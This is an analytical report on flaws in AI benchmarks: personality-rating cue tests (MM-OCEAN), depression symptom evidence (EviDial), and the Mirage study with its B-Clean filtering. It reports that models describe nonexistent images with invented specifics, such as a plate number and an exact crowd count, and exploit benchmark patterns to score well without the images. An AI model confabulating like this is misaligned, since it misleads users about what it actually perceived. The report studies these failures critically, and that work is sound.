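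Near-independence is compatible with Kang and colleagues' suspicion that ratings mostly rest on something other than the behaviours in the questions. If models formed their ratings from those behaviours, passing the cue test should make a correct rating much more likely than it does. If the suspicion is right, a model's correct rating may come from luck or a prior even when it passes every test for a video, and the Holistic-Grounding Rate (HR) is too high. But the weak link could also mean that the questions measure a skill that rating doesn't need.

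The averages can't show how often a model fails the cue test on correctly rated videos compared with wrongly rated ones. Kang and colleagues say they will release each model's per-video results with the dataset, which would let anyone count this. A better analysis would treat each trait separately and compare videos of similar difficulty. For extraversion, it would compare a model's answers about extraversion cues on videos where it rated extraversion correctly with its answers on videos where it rated extraversion wrongly.

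### What a failed cue question measures

To pass the test, a model must answer at least half the questions correctly. The number of questions varies because the text-only filter removed some, so the chance of passing by guessing at random among the six options also varies.

| Questions on the video | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.2% |
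| 5 | 3 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 4 | 1.8% |

The average video has 4.8 questions. Removing one question from a five-question video makes a model nearly four times as likely to pass by luck. Lucky passes are rare enough to explain little of the strong models' success, but they make weak models harder to compare.

Kang and colleagues tested the pass marks by trying three values for each task. The ranking on HR was stable, and the same three closed models and the same three open models stayed on top in 21 of the 27 combinations. The other six all required an explanation grade of 8. This is reassuring about HR as a ranking, but they published these results only for HR, not for PR. PR could change more. Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 40% has no effect on a video with four questions, but it cuts the requirement from three correct answers to two on a video with five.

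The questions also don't depend on which evidence the model cited. A model might rate someone as introverted because of a flat voice, mention the voice in its explanation, and then be asked about eyebrows. The question about the speaker's mouth at 12.6 seconds identifies the region only by the coordinates of a box's corner and the box's size, given to three decimal places. Failing to decode these numbers is a real weakness in a video model, but it is poor evidence about how the model judged the speaker's character.

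Other questions depend on interpretation. One describes a speaker who leans in with wide eyes and raised brows. The answer key counts this as support for high agreeableness and marks "high extraversion", justified by the speaker's social energy, as wrong. Many people would hesitate between the two. A model wrote the key after another model had generated justifications for the reference ratings, so an answer may be marked wrong only because it differs from the models' account of the speaker.

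Some failures come from the multiple-choice format itself. Kang and colleagues measured how unevenly each model spread its answers over the letters A to F, as a standard deviation in percentage points. An even spread gives 0, and always choosing the same letter gives about 37. GPT-5.5 scored 0.7, GPT-4o-mini 10.2 and MiniCPM-o 2.6 19.5. Every model above 10 finished in the bottom third on the cue questions. They treat a high score as an easily computed warning sign of weak cue retrieval, but a model that picks one letter too often would do badly on any multiple-choice test.

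The difficulty analysis also includes 153 questions (1.8% of its set) that no model answered correctly. The MM-OCEAN paper calls these "human-only", although its leaderboard has no human score. If 27 models guessed blindly and independently, at least one would get a given question right more than 99% of the time. So the wrong options on these questions must be very attractive to models, or some of the answers marked correct are wrong. Testing people on these questions under the same conditions would help show which explanation is right.

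Kang and colleagues concede that a high PR may partly reflect which cues the questions cover and which wrong options they include. This is hard to reconcile with calling every failure a prejudice.

### A judge that knows the reference rating

In the explanation task, the model judge, GPT-4o-mini, is not given the video. It can check an explanation against the list of recorded behaviours, but it cannot confirm a real behaviour that the list leaves out.

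Kang and colleagues worried that the judge might reward fluent writing, so they compared its grades for explanations of correct and wrong trait ratings. For every model, explanations of wrong ratings scored lower, by 2.1 to 3.4 points out of 10. The researchers take this as evidence that the judge grades correctness instead of style. It probably does, but it also receives the reference rating, so it may mark an explanation down because the rating is wrong. One of its four criteria also concerns whether the explanation points in the right direction. The explanation grade is therefore partly a second score for the rating.

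This matters for the Confabulation Rate (CR), the share of correctly rated videos whose explanations score below 7. A video counts as correctly rated even if only three of its five traits are right, but the explanation grade averages over all five. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.99 on explanations of correct ratings and 5.00 on explanations of incorrect ones. Its expected average is therefore about 6.8 with three traits right, which is below 7, and about 7.4 with four right. On the same independence assumption as before, about 62% of the videos that Haiku rated correctly had exactly three traits right. So a good part of its 44.6% CR may come from the two traits it rated wrongly rather than from incoherent reasoning about the ones it got right.

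To test whether the results depended on using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Kang and colleagues regraded explanations for 200 videos with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.92. GPT-4o-mini graded its own explanations and GPT-4o's about one point higher than the other judges did. Most of that gap is general leniency, because GPT-4o-mini graded 0.7 and 1.0 points higher than the other two judges across all the models.

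The choice of judge therefore hardly affects which model leads, but it could greatly change how many explanations pass a mark of 7. Using a judge one point harsher is roughly equivalent to raising the mark to 8, which leaves even the best model with an HR below 5%. All three judges also received the same information, including the reference rating, so their agreement can't show that their grades are independent of that rating. Judges can also make other kinds of errors, even without an answer key.

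### Correct according to first impressions

So far, this report has treated the reference ratings as correct, but they record how strangers ranked people after fifteen seconds. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) examined the original choices behind these ratings in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*. When crowd workers chose whether a man or a woman was friendlier, the question used for extraversion, they picked the woman 55.3% of the time. After ChaLearn converted the choices into scores, the woman had the higher extraversion score in 61.6% of the same pairs.

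The pattern was similar for ethnicity. In pairs of an African-American and a Caucasian speaker (the dataset's labels), workers picked the Caucasian speaker as more imaginative 53.6% of the time, and the Caucasian speaker had the higher openness score in 59.1% of pairs. Workers also favoured faces that a neural network had scored as more attractive, especially when comparing two women. They tended to prefer older men on most traits and younger women on all of them.

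Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that converting choices to scores can magnify bias. Some increase is expected even if the preference itself has not grown. Single choices contain a lot of chance, and fitted scores average much of it out, so a slight but steady preference decides more of the pairs. The researchers also can't tell from their analysis how much of the tilt is unfair, since the women in these clips may have acted friendlier. But the attractiveness results make it hard to believe that behaviour explains everything.

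A model that shares these biases will sometimes match the reference because of them. The cue test won't reliably detect this, because the trait justifications behind the questions start from the crowd's rating. If workers called a woman friendly partly because of her looks, the justification could still cite her smile. A model with the same bias could rate her "high", identify the smile when asked, and pass both tests. A model that ignored her looks could give a more careful rating and be marked wrong.

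PR can therefore undercount stereotyped ratings as well as overcount them. Kang and colleagues limit their claims to apparent personality and warn against treating the scores as objective truth across cultures. These caveats address what a rating means, but not whether prejudice produced it. Researchers could use ChaLearn's gender and ethnicity labels to check directly whether models match the crowd's rating more often when that rating fits the group pattern.

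### Accurate impressions without named cues

A rating can be based on a speaker's behaviour even if the rater doesn't identify which behaviour. In *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) pooled 38 results on how well people judge others from less than five minutes of behaviour. The studies compared the judgments with outcomes such as whether a speaker was lying or how a supervisor rated a therapist. The average correlation was 0.39, which they equate with classifying people correctly nearly 70% of the time. Judgments from under thirty seconds were about as accurate as those from five minutes. These were mostly the combined judgments of groups, so a single observer would usually be less accurate.

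Kang and colleagues cite Ambady and Rosenthal's work to support the view that accurate judgment depends on specific small cues and not on overall impressions. Ambady and Rosenthal themselves give overall impressions much more credit. One of their explanations for accurate judgments is tacit knowledge, which lets people respond to cues they can't describe. They also cite evidence that people sometimes judge better when they don't stop to find reasons. They also suggest that some stereotypes are partly true, in part because people come to fit the way others treat them. If that is right, a rating can be both prejudiced and accurate, even when checked against a better standard than the crowd's opinion.

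The psychologist David Funder's 1995 theory, the Realistic Accuracy Model, helps clarify the disagreement. For a judgement to be accurate, the person being judged must do something relevant to the trait, and the judge must have access to that behaviour, detect it and use it correctly. Kang and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their trait justifications to apply this theory. But none of these steps requires the judge to put the cue into words. Someone could find the young man in the video-editing clip reserved because his gaze kept dropping, without realising that this was the reason, and then fail a question about when it dropped.

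It would be a stretch to assume that language models, like people, can judge accurately without being able to explain how. The evidence that people can do this comes from checking their judgments against outside outcomes, and MM-OCEAN has only the crowd's impressions. Altering only the person's gaze in a clip would show whether the model's rating depends on it, without relying on the model's explanation.

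Someone who loses a job because of a personality rating may want to see the evidence for it, even if the rating is accurate. Kang and colleagues write that the EU AI Act classes systems that judge personality for hiring or education as high-risk and requires every prediction to come with evidence explaining it. The 2024 text they cite supports the first claim better than the second. It lists systems for recruiting and evaluating job candidates as high-risk. It also gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not require every prediction to cite observed behaviour.

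## Depression ratings from interviews: the EviDial audit

In MM-OCEAN, each clip came with about a dozen behaviours that annotators had confirmed, so a model that failed the cue test had usually missed or misread something in the clip. A depression interview, by contrast, may not contain the evidence for a rating. EviDial, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often that evidence is missing. It uses only text transcripts, which leave out the patient's voice and face.

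Xu and colleagues call it "textually unsupported correctness" when a model, as in the earlier example, correctly predicts "no sleep disturbance" from an interview that never mentions sleep.

### When a statement counts as evidence

EviDial's basic unit is a cell, which pairs one transcript with one symptom. The reference label comes from the matching item on a clinical scale, and the symptom counts as present if the score is above zero.

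A judge decides whether the transcript supports either answer by collecting the statements relevant to the symptom and applying four checks to each. The scope example in the table is invented, and the others come from Xu and colleagues.

| Check | What a statement must do | A statement about sleep that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Concern the person being assessed | "My mother can't sleep at all" |
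| Time | Fall within the period that the scale covers | "I had terrible insomnia in college" |
| Scope | Cover enough of the symptom for the conclusion | "I fall asleep easily", as proof of no sleep problem |
| Withdrawal | Stand uncorrected for the rest of the interview | "I haven't been sleeping well this week", later changed to last month |

The statements that pass determine the cell's evidence state:

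- **Absent:** no statement passes.
- **Partial:** some statements pass, but they leave both answers possible.
- **Conflicting:** the statements contradict each other, so neither answer fits them all.
- **Sufficient:** the statements leave only one possible answer.

A cell can therefore be "absent" even if the person talked about sleep at length, provided that every remark failed a check.

The scope check makes "no symptom" much harder to support than "symptom present". One qualifying complaint is enough to establish a symptom, but ruling it out requires statements that cover all its parts. For example, the sleep item on the PHQ-8, a common depression questionnaire, includes trouble falling asleep, trouble staying asleep and sleeping too much, so someone who says they fall asleep easily has ruled out only the first.

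### Two rates with the same numerator

EviDial's main measure is the Unsupported-Correct Rate:

UCR = (U + D) / (N − R)

U is the number of correct predictions on cells with absent, partial or conflicting evidence. D is the number of correct predictions on cells where the evidence is sufficient but supports a different score from the one on the questionnaire, as when someone describes insomnia in the interview after scoring zero for it on the questionnaire. N is the number of planned predictions, and R is the number of completed predictions whose evidence state is unresolved.

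The second measure, hit caliber, has the same numerator but divides by correct predictions only:

Hit caliber = (U + D) / (C − R_c)

C is the number of correct predictions, and R_c is the number of those with an unresolved evidence state. Despite the name, a high hit caliber is bad. It corresponds to MM-OCEAN's Prejudice Rate, but depends on what the transcript contains rather than on what the model can identify.

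When a model declines to answer more often, UCR can fall much more than hit caliber. In one experiment described below, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 52 of 87 cells correctly, and 43 of those answers were unsupported, so its UCR was 49.4% and its hit caliber 82.7%. With a more cautious prompt, 18 of its 26 correct answers were unsupported. UCR fell by more than half, to 20.7%, while hit caliber fell only to 69.2%. Technical failures also lower UCR, because a request that returns nothing still counts in N.

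### Most of the missing evidence is in one dataset

The main audit covers eight symptoms for each of 343 people, or 2,744 cells. Seventy-two were patients in PDCH, a set of psychiatric consultations from a Chinese hospital, paired with ratings on the Hamilton depression scale. The other 271 took part in E-DAIC, a set of English interviews conducted by an animated virtual interviewer and paired with PHQ-8 scores.

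Three language models judged the evidence, and a statistical model combined their verdicts into one reference state per cell. It classed the evidence as absent in 42.6% of cells, partial in 40.2%, sufficient in 17.1% and conflicting in none. The headline figure of 82.8% is the sum of the absent and partial shares.

The pooled figure combines two very different sources. Evidence was sufficient for 74.1% of PDCH cells (about 427 of 576) and 1.9% of E-DAIC cells (about 41 of 2,168). The pooled figure mostly reflects E-DAIC, which supplies 79% of all cells. If the two sources counted equally, the share without sufficient evidence would be 62%.

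The way the E-DAIC data were collected helps explain its low figure. As Lin (2026) notes in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, participants filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview. The questionnaire asked how often each symptom had troubled them over the previous two weeks, whereas the interviewer asked about their lives more generally. *Task Validity* (2026), the documentation for a program that scores the earlier DAIC-WOZ interviews, points out that participants often mention a symptom without saying how often it occurs, and treats this as a lack of information that a better model could not fix.

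People in E-DAIC talk about feeling depressed. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) used a language model to mark passages dense in depressive content, and all 275 participants had at least ten seconds of such speech. Classifiers trained on the text scored these passages much higher for depression than the others. But a passage can make low mood obvious and still contain nothing about appetite or concentration in the past two weeks.

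The released E-DAIC transcripts also contain only the participant's side of the conversation. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a participant answers "yes I do" when asked whether they still go to therapy. A reader of the transcript would have to guess the question.

Restoring the questions creates a different problem, because the interviewer's follow-ups depend on earlier answers. Watawana and colleagues trained some classifiers only on the interviewer's words and others only on the participant's. On the E-DAIC test interviews, one type of classifier scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's, where 1 is perfect. On the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the same type did worse with the interviewer's words than with the participant's. Still, the E-DAIC result shows that a model can sometimes get the diagnosis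 right from the questions without using anything the participant said.

Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reformat the E-DAIC transcripts, which worked for 271 of 275. Nobody has independently checked whether the new versions preserve the clinical meaning, so they limit their claims to the processed text. If the model dropped a participant's remark about sleep, the cell would look empty, so the 1.9% figure may be too low for the original interviews. The effect of reformatting also can't be separated from the other differences between E-DAIC and PDCH, such as language and clinical scale.

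Results look very different when interviews are designed to cover each symptom. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists interviewed 101 cancer patients and rated 39 items during the conversation. Three models then rated the same items from the transcript, with the relevant excerpt marked. Their agreement with the psychiatrists was between 0.82 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o disagreed with the psychiatrists about whether a symptom was clinically significant on 248 of 3,931 ratings, and a psychiatrist who reviewed these cases attributed 97 to ambiguity in what the patient said. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether evidence supported the correct ratings, so their result isn't directly comparable to EviDial's. It does suggest that the shortage of evidence in E-DAIC comes from pairing its type of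 interview with its questionnaire, and that symptoms can be rated from speech without such a shortage.

### Three models, four prompts

Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-mini and Qwen-plus on 87 cells from 76 people. All three are small models, and each made one prediction per cell under each of four prompts:

- The direct prompt asked whether the symptom was present and allowed the model to abstain.
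- The quotation prompt also required a decisive quote from the patient, and told the model to check its subject, time and scope.
- The gated prompt asked for a yes-or-no prediction together with a judgement of whether the context was sufficient, and discarded the prediction if it wasn't.
- The structured prompt asked for the evidence, its state and the direction it pointed in, with abstention unless the evidence was sufficient.

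With the direct prompt, each model got 52 cells right. Qwen-plus answered only 69 cells, so its accuracy on those was 75.4%, compared with about 63% for the other two. On 42 cells, all three models were right. According to the reference, only eight of these had sufficient evidence for the answer, 28 had absent or partial evidence, and six had sufficient evidence for the opposite answer.

The table gives the results for the two models with complete published figures. The counts follow from the published rates.

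| Model and prompt | Answered (of 87) | Correct, supported | Correct, unsupported | UCR | Hit caliber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, direct | 82 | 9 | 43 | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemini, quotation | 78 | 9 | 47 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| Gemini, gated | 30 | 8 | 18 | 20.7% | 69.2% |
| Gemini, structured | 86 | 1 | 31 | 35.6% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, direct | 83 | 10 | 42 | 48.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, quotation | 71 | 11 | 41 | 47.1% | 78.8% |
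| GPT-5-mini, gated | 59 | 10 | 35 | 40.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, structured | 46 | 4 | 32 | 36.8% | 88.9% |

Requiring models to quote the interview barely changed the number of unsupported correct answers, which rose by four for Gemini and fell by one for each of the other models. A model can nearly always find something to quote, but the requirement can't supply evidence that the interview lacks.

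The gated prompt had a larger effect. Xu and colleagues stress its main drawback, which is that the models answered only 34.5% to 67.8% of cells. But most of the answers Gemini dropped were wrong or unsupported. Compared with the direct prompt, it lost 25 unsupported correct answers and one supported one, and its wrong answers fell from 30 to four. Qwen-plus lost 22 unsupported correct answers and two supported ones. GPT-5-mini improved less, and its UCR could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 51%, so chance might explain the change.

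The structured prompt failed with Gemini, which abstained on only one of 87 cells despite instructions to abstain without sufficient evidence. It got only 32 of the other 86 right, and 31 of those 32 correct answers were unsupported. That rate, 96.9%, is the highest Xu and colleagues report. The lowest, 69.2%, comes from the same model with the gated prompt.

### The problem with a correct "no"

No cell in the reference has sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent. Every correct "no symptom" prediction therefore counts as unsupported and adds to the UCR, even if the patient denied the symptom outright and the model reported the denial accurately.

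The strict scope rule is only part of the cause. When Xu and colleagues inserted clear denials into transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 10 of 16 as sufficient evidence of absence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified none of five that way. In the main data, a simple vote among the judges put six cells in this category, but the statistical model assigned them to other states. So the data probably contain some cells with sufficient evidence of absence that the method missed.

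Xu and colleagues respond that the gap also appears where the rule is lenient. One good statement would be enough to support a "symptom present" label, yet 76.0% of cells with that label lack sufficient evidence, compared with 91.7% of cells labelled "no symptom". This is a good answer to the charge that the rule for denials created the whole gap. But the 76.0% again mostly reflects E-DAIC, because PDCH has only about 149 cells without sufficient evidence across both labels, so at least 1,000 of the roughly 1,170 unsupported "symptom present" cells must come from E-DAIC.

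The missing negatives also make hit caliber a poor way to compare models. A model that matched every label in the full audit would be right on all the "no symptom" cells, and about 87% of its correct answers would count as unsupported. A program that printed "symptom present" for every cell, without reading anything, would score 76%. That would make it look better grounded than the perfect model and all three tested models with the direct prompt (81% to 83%), although the 87 test cells may have a different mix of labels from the full audit.

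Xu and colleagues also observe that the models' rates fall on both sides of 82.8%, the share of all cells without sufficient evidence. They would expect this pattern if the models differed mainly in how much they were exposed to the mismatch between labels and transcripts, rather than in how well they used evidence. The 69.2–96.9% range is best read as describing how well correct answers indicate competence on these datasets.

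How a model rates symptoms that were never discussed still matters a great deal in practice. Lin had 11 open models rate DAIC-WOZ interviews under several instructions, one of which told them to rate only symptoms the participant explicitly reported and to treat undiscussed symptoms as absent. Compared with the other instructions, it cut the median share of people flagged for depression by 27 percentage points. The choice of model also explained nearly three times as much of the variation in scores as stable differences between participants did. Lin's models were fairly small and did not reason before answering, but one would expect these results if the transcripts often contain too little information to settle a rating and each model handles the missing information differently.

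### How reliable is the evidence reference?

The 82.8% figure depends on three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen judged nearly every cell, but Claude judged fewer than half of the Chinese cells and Gemini judged none of them. For more than half of PDCH's cells, the reference therefore depends on at most one verdict, usually Qwen's. The contrast between 74.1% and 1.9% is partly a comparison between different sets of judges.

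Xu and colleagues also tested the judges on transcripts they had altered in known ways, such as by deleting the evidence, adding a later retraction, or inserting a remark about someone else's symptoms. They set a pass mark of 85%, and no judge came close on any kind of change. The best result was Gemini's 20 out of 61. Qwen, the judge with the widest coverage, succeeded only twice in total, though some of its responses were missing. The task was reasonable, since people given the altered transcripts identified the intended state 80% to 92% of the time.

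One of these failures came when the researchers inserted a remark about another person but left the original evidence in place, so the right verdict was still "sufficient". Claude gave that verdict in two of 11 cases, and Gemini and Qwen in none. Judges that miss sufficient evidence would make the gap look larger than it is. Xu and colleagues argue that the gap is too big for errors to explain, since changing 10% to 13% of cells would still leave most cells unsupported. They acknowledge that this argument holds only for random errors, not for errors that all go in one direction.

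The analysis of agreement between judges is less informative than it first appears. An earlier panel of five model-based judging protocols agreed unanimously on 73.1% of 5,283 cells. To estimate how much independent information the five provided, Xu and colleagues calculated the participation ratio from the eigenvalues λ of the correlations between their votes:

PR_eig = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Five judges with uncorrelated votes would score 5, and five identical judges would score 1. The panel scored 1.40, which could come from good judges with independent errors as well as from judges with shared errors. It therefore doesn't follow that the panel provides the information of about 1.4 independent raters, as the paper's main text claims. The paper's appendix shows why. Suppose five judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of cells, with the two possible answers equally common. Their votes correlate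 at 0.81 because they usually all give the correct answer, and the score is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.81²), or 1.38.

Human labels provide the best support for the reference. Two annotators labelled 120 cells without seeing the models' verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. The reference matched the human labels on 76.5% of cells. When Xu and colleagues rescored the test cells that had human labels, the average unsupported share of correct predictions fell only from 81.8% to 79.1%, and no combination of model and prompt changed by more than 4.9 points. If the judges had often missed sufficient evidence, the share should have fallen much more.

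But the annotators applied the same definitions as the judges, so they could not show whether those definitions are too strict. A smaller comparison suggests that the strictness matters. Xu and colleagues matched 29 cells to existing human annotations and found agreement on either 8 or 23, depending on how they interpreted the rule about time.

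## Questions answered without the image: the Mirage study

MM-OCEAN and EviDial depend on a record of the evidence, which people or model judges had to compile item by item. A removal test, such as Lee's black-screen experiment, doesn't need this record because it only compares a model's accuracy with and without the image.

*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed*, a 2026 commentary, traces the idea back about a decade. In 2017, for example, Goyal and colleagues found that a model with no access to the images could answer 67% of the yes/no questions in a leading benchmark and 27% of the open-ended ones. In March 2026, a Stanford team published the Mirage study, which ran removal tests on the frontier models of the time. The team uses "mirage" for an answer that treats a missing image as if it were there, as distinct from a hallucination, which gets details wrong about an image the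 model did receive.

### Descriptions of images that don't exist

The team first built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions with no images, ten in each of 20 categories. They cover subjects such as X-rays, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams, and the prompts do not mention that the image is missing. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

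GPT-5 then checked whether each response acknowledged the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. According to the 2026 commentary, it was 43% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for the newer GPT-5.1. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark testing, raised the rate for nearly every model. In the companies' own chat apps, responses acknowledged the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely reversed this effect.

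The judge reads only the response, so it could easily misclassify some. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran the same judging instructions on a smaller model and compared its labels with human labels for 420 responses. This judge agreed well with people when the tested model had received a blank image. It did much worse when the tested model had received the wrong image, because it often counted an accurate description of that image as a mirage. Phantom-0 has no wrong images, so its rates are probably about right.

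A mirage rate can't show how much of a benchmark score comes from text. Phantom-0's questions have no correct answers, and a model that never flags a missing image might still score poorly without one.

### The mirage score

For that, the Stanford team compared accuracy with and without images on six established benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. The mirage score is

M = A₀ / A₁

where A₀ is accuracy without the image and A₁ is accuracy with it. Four frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept between 70% and 80% of their accuracy on average. The commentary gives a range of 60% to 99% for individual pairs of model and benchmark, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

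This ratio gives a model credit for guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% on a yes/no test with images and 60% without. Its mirage score is 75%, although coin flips would have earned 50 of those 60 points. Subtracting the chance level c from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio:

M_c = (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c)

For the same model, this is 10/30, or 33%. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme real case in *Seeing without Looking*. They tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% with the photographs and exactly 50% without them. It clearly needed the photographs, yet its uncorrected mirage score would be 52%.

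| Test | With image | Without image | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented yes/no test | 80% | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 52% | 0% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |

The last row uses the Stanford team's figures for MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, and assumes five options per question. Correcting for guessing lowers that score too, but most of it remains, so guessing alone can't explain the result. The correction matters most for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because the team used only its 430 yes/no questions.

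The team also reports that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images added, which is equivalent to every mirage score being above 50%. On a yes/no benchmark, coin flips would guarantee a score of at least 50%, however well the model could interpret images.

The statement also conflicts with counts elsewhere in the paper. By those counts, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (32%) without images, against 68.8% with them, which gives a mirage score of 47%. Its score on MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert medical questions, is 49%. If the counts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were swapped by mistake, correcting them raises all the scores above 50% and removes the conflict. Alternatively, the counts may come from a different run.

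Images improve accuracy far more on some benchmarks than on others. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models questions from ten sources, with and without the images, and averaged the models' accuracy.

| Benchmark | Subject | Without image | With image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% | 77 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 34% | 88% | 54 |
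| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert medicine | 41% | 43% | 1 |

Nobody can work out an invoice total from the question "What is the total?", whereas a detailed medical question often describes the patient. But the benchmarks also differ in format, since the first three consist almost entirely of open-ended questions and the last three are multiple choice. The figures are also rough because they leave out empty responses, which GPT-5.5 returned for 79% of the questions without images, and because a length limit cut some answers short.

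### Removing the image silently, or saying so

In the runs used to calculate the mirage score, the team removed the image without telling the model, and the prompt still referred to an image. On three benchmarks, the team also tested GPT-5.1 by telling it that the image was missing and that it should "take your best guess based on your knowledge". Accuracy was lower on all three than with silent removal. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, covers 30 subjects. GPT-5.1 did better with silent removal in 23 of them, better when told to guess in five, and equally well in two. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two prompts were equally good.

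The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but that when it behaves as though an image were present, it also exploits patterns it doesn't use when guessing. One of their side experiments fits this inference. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, as one would expect if the model had learned something specific to those benchmarks.

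One model and one change of wording are limited evidence for two modes of working. The new instruction also asked for a written reason, which could affect accuracy by itself. It is safer to conclude that benchmark developers who screen questions by telling a model that the image is missing may underestimate how many it can answer without one.

### A text-only model at the top of a chest X-ray benchmark

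In the study's most quoted result, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, without the X-rays. The trained model outscored every frontier multimodal model and the human radiologists on ReXVQA's held-out test. Qwen had released the original model about nine months before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions before this training.

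The result reflects how the questions were written. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o turned radiologists' written reports into bullet points, and the bullet points into four-option questions. They withheld the images so that GPT-4o couldn't misread them. Seven automatic checks then covered areas such as formatting, depth and agreement with clinical guidelines, but none tested whether a model could answer without the X-ray.

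GPT-4o probably left patterns in the nearly 700,000 questions it wrote this way. For example, more than a third ask which finding is absent, and radiology reports tend to rule out the same few conditions. A model trained on 100,000 examples can learn which options GPT-4o usually makes correct. The five frontier models that Ahmed and colleagues tested had no such training for this comparison, but they still averaged 61% without the X-rays, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

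"Beat radiologists" needs qualification. The human scores in the ReXVQA paper come from three radiology residents, doctors still in training, who read about 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.27%, but with so few cases, that figure could easily be off by five or six points. The residents also hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The experiment shows that a top score on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. It doesn't suggest that text can replace an X-ray in a clinic, where no one supplies four options written by GPT-4o.

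### B-Clean, step by step

The Stanford team's remedy is B-Clean, a procedure for removing questions that models can answer without the image. It has four steps:

1. Give every candidate model the whole benchmark without images and list the questions that each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then also remove whatever it can answer.
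4. Test all the candidates on the remaining questions, with images.

The team applied the method, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. The table's guessing row shows how much of each benchmark would be removed if three models picked answers at random, assuming four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
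| Questions before | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| Questions after | 428 | 514 | 240 |
| Share removed | 75.3% | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Share that three random guessers would remove | 57.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

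A random guesser has a 0.8 chance of missing a five-option question, so three independent guessers have a 0.8³, or 51.2%, chance of all missing it. With three guessers, B-Clean would therefore discard 48.8% of a sound benchmark. It removed more than that from every benchmark, so the models had some real ability to answer without images. But the size of a cleaned benchmark depends heavily on how many models take part. With ten guessers, B-Clean would discard 89%.

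Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their own data and similarly concluded that such counts are not very informative for multiple-choice and yes/no questions. On 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of their five models answered correctly without the image, while five random guessers would have reached 69.9%. The shortfall doesn't mean that the models were worse than random, because empty and truncated responses counted as failures. Ahmed and colleagues put more weight on open-ended questions, which are hard to get right by luck. On 17.5% of these, at least one model answered correctly without the image.

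#### Why MicroVQA falls so far

Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) had already tried to remove this weakness from *MicroVQA*. They had biologists write the original questions and answers, then used a language model to turn them into multiple choice. GPT-4o scored 93% on the first version without seeing an image, mainly because many of the wrong options were vague or easy to rule out. Burgess and colleagues then built a program that rewrote questions until such shortcuts stopped working.

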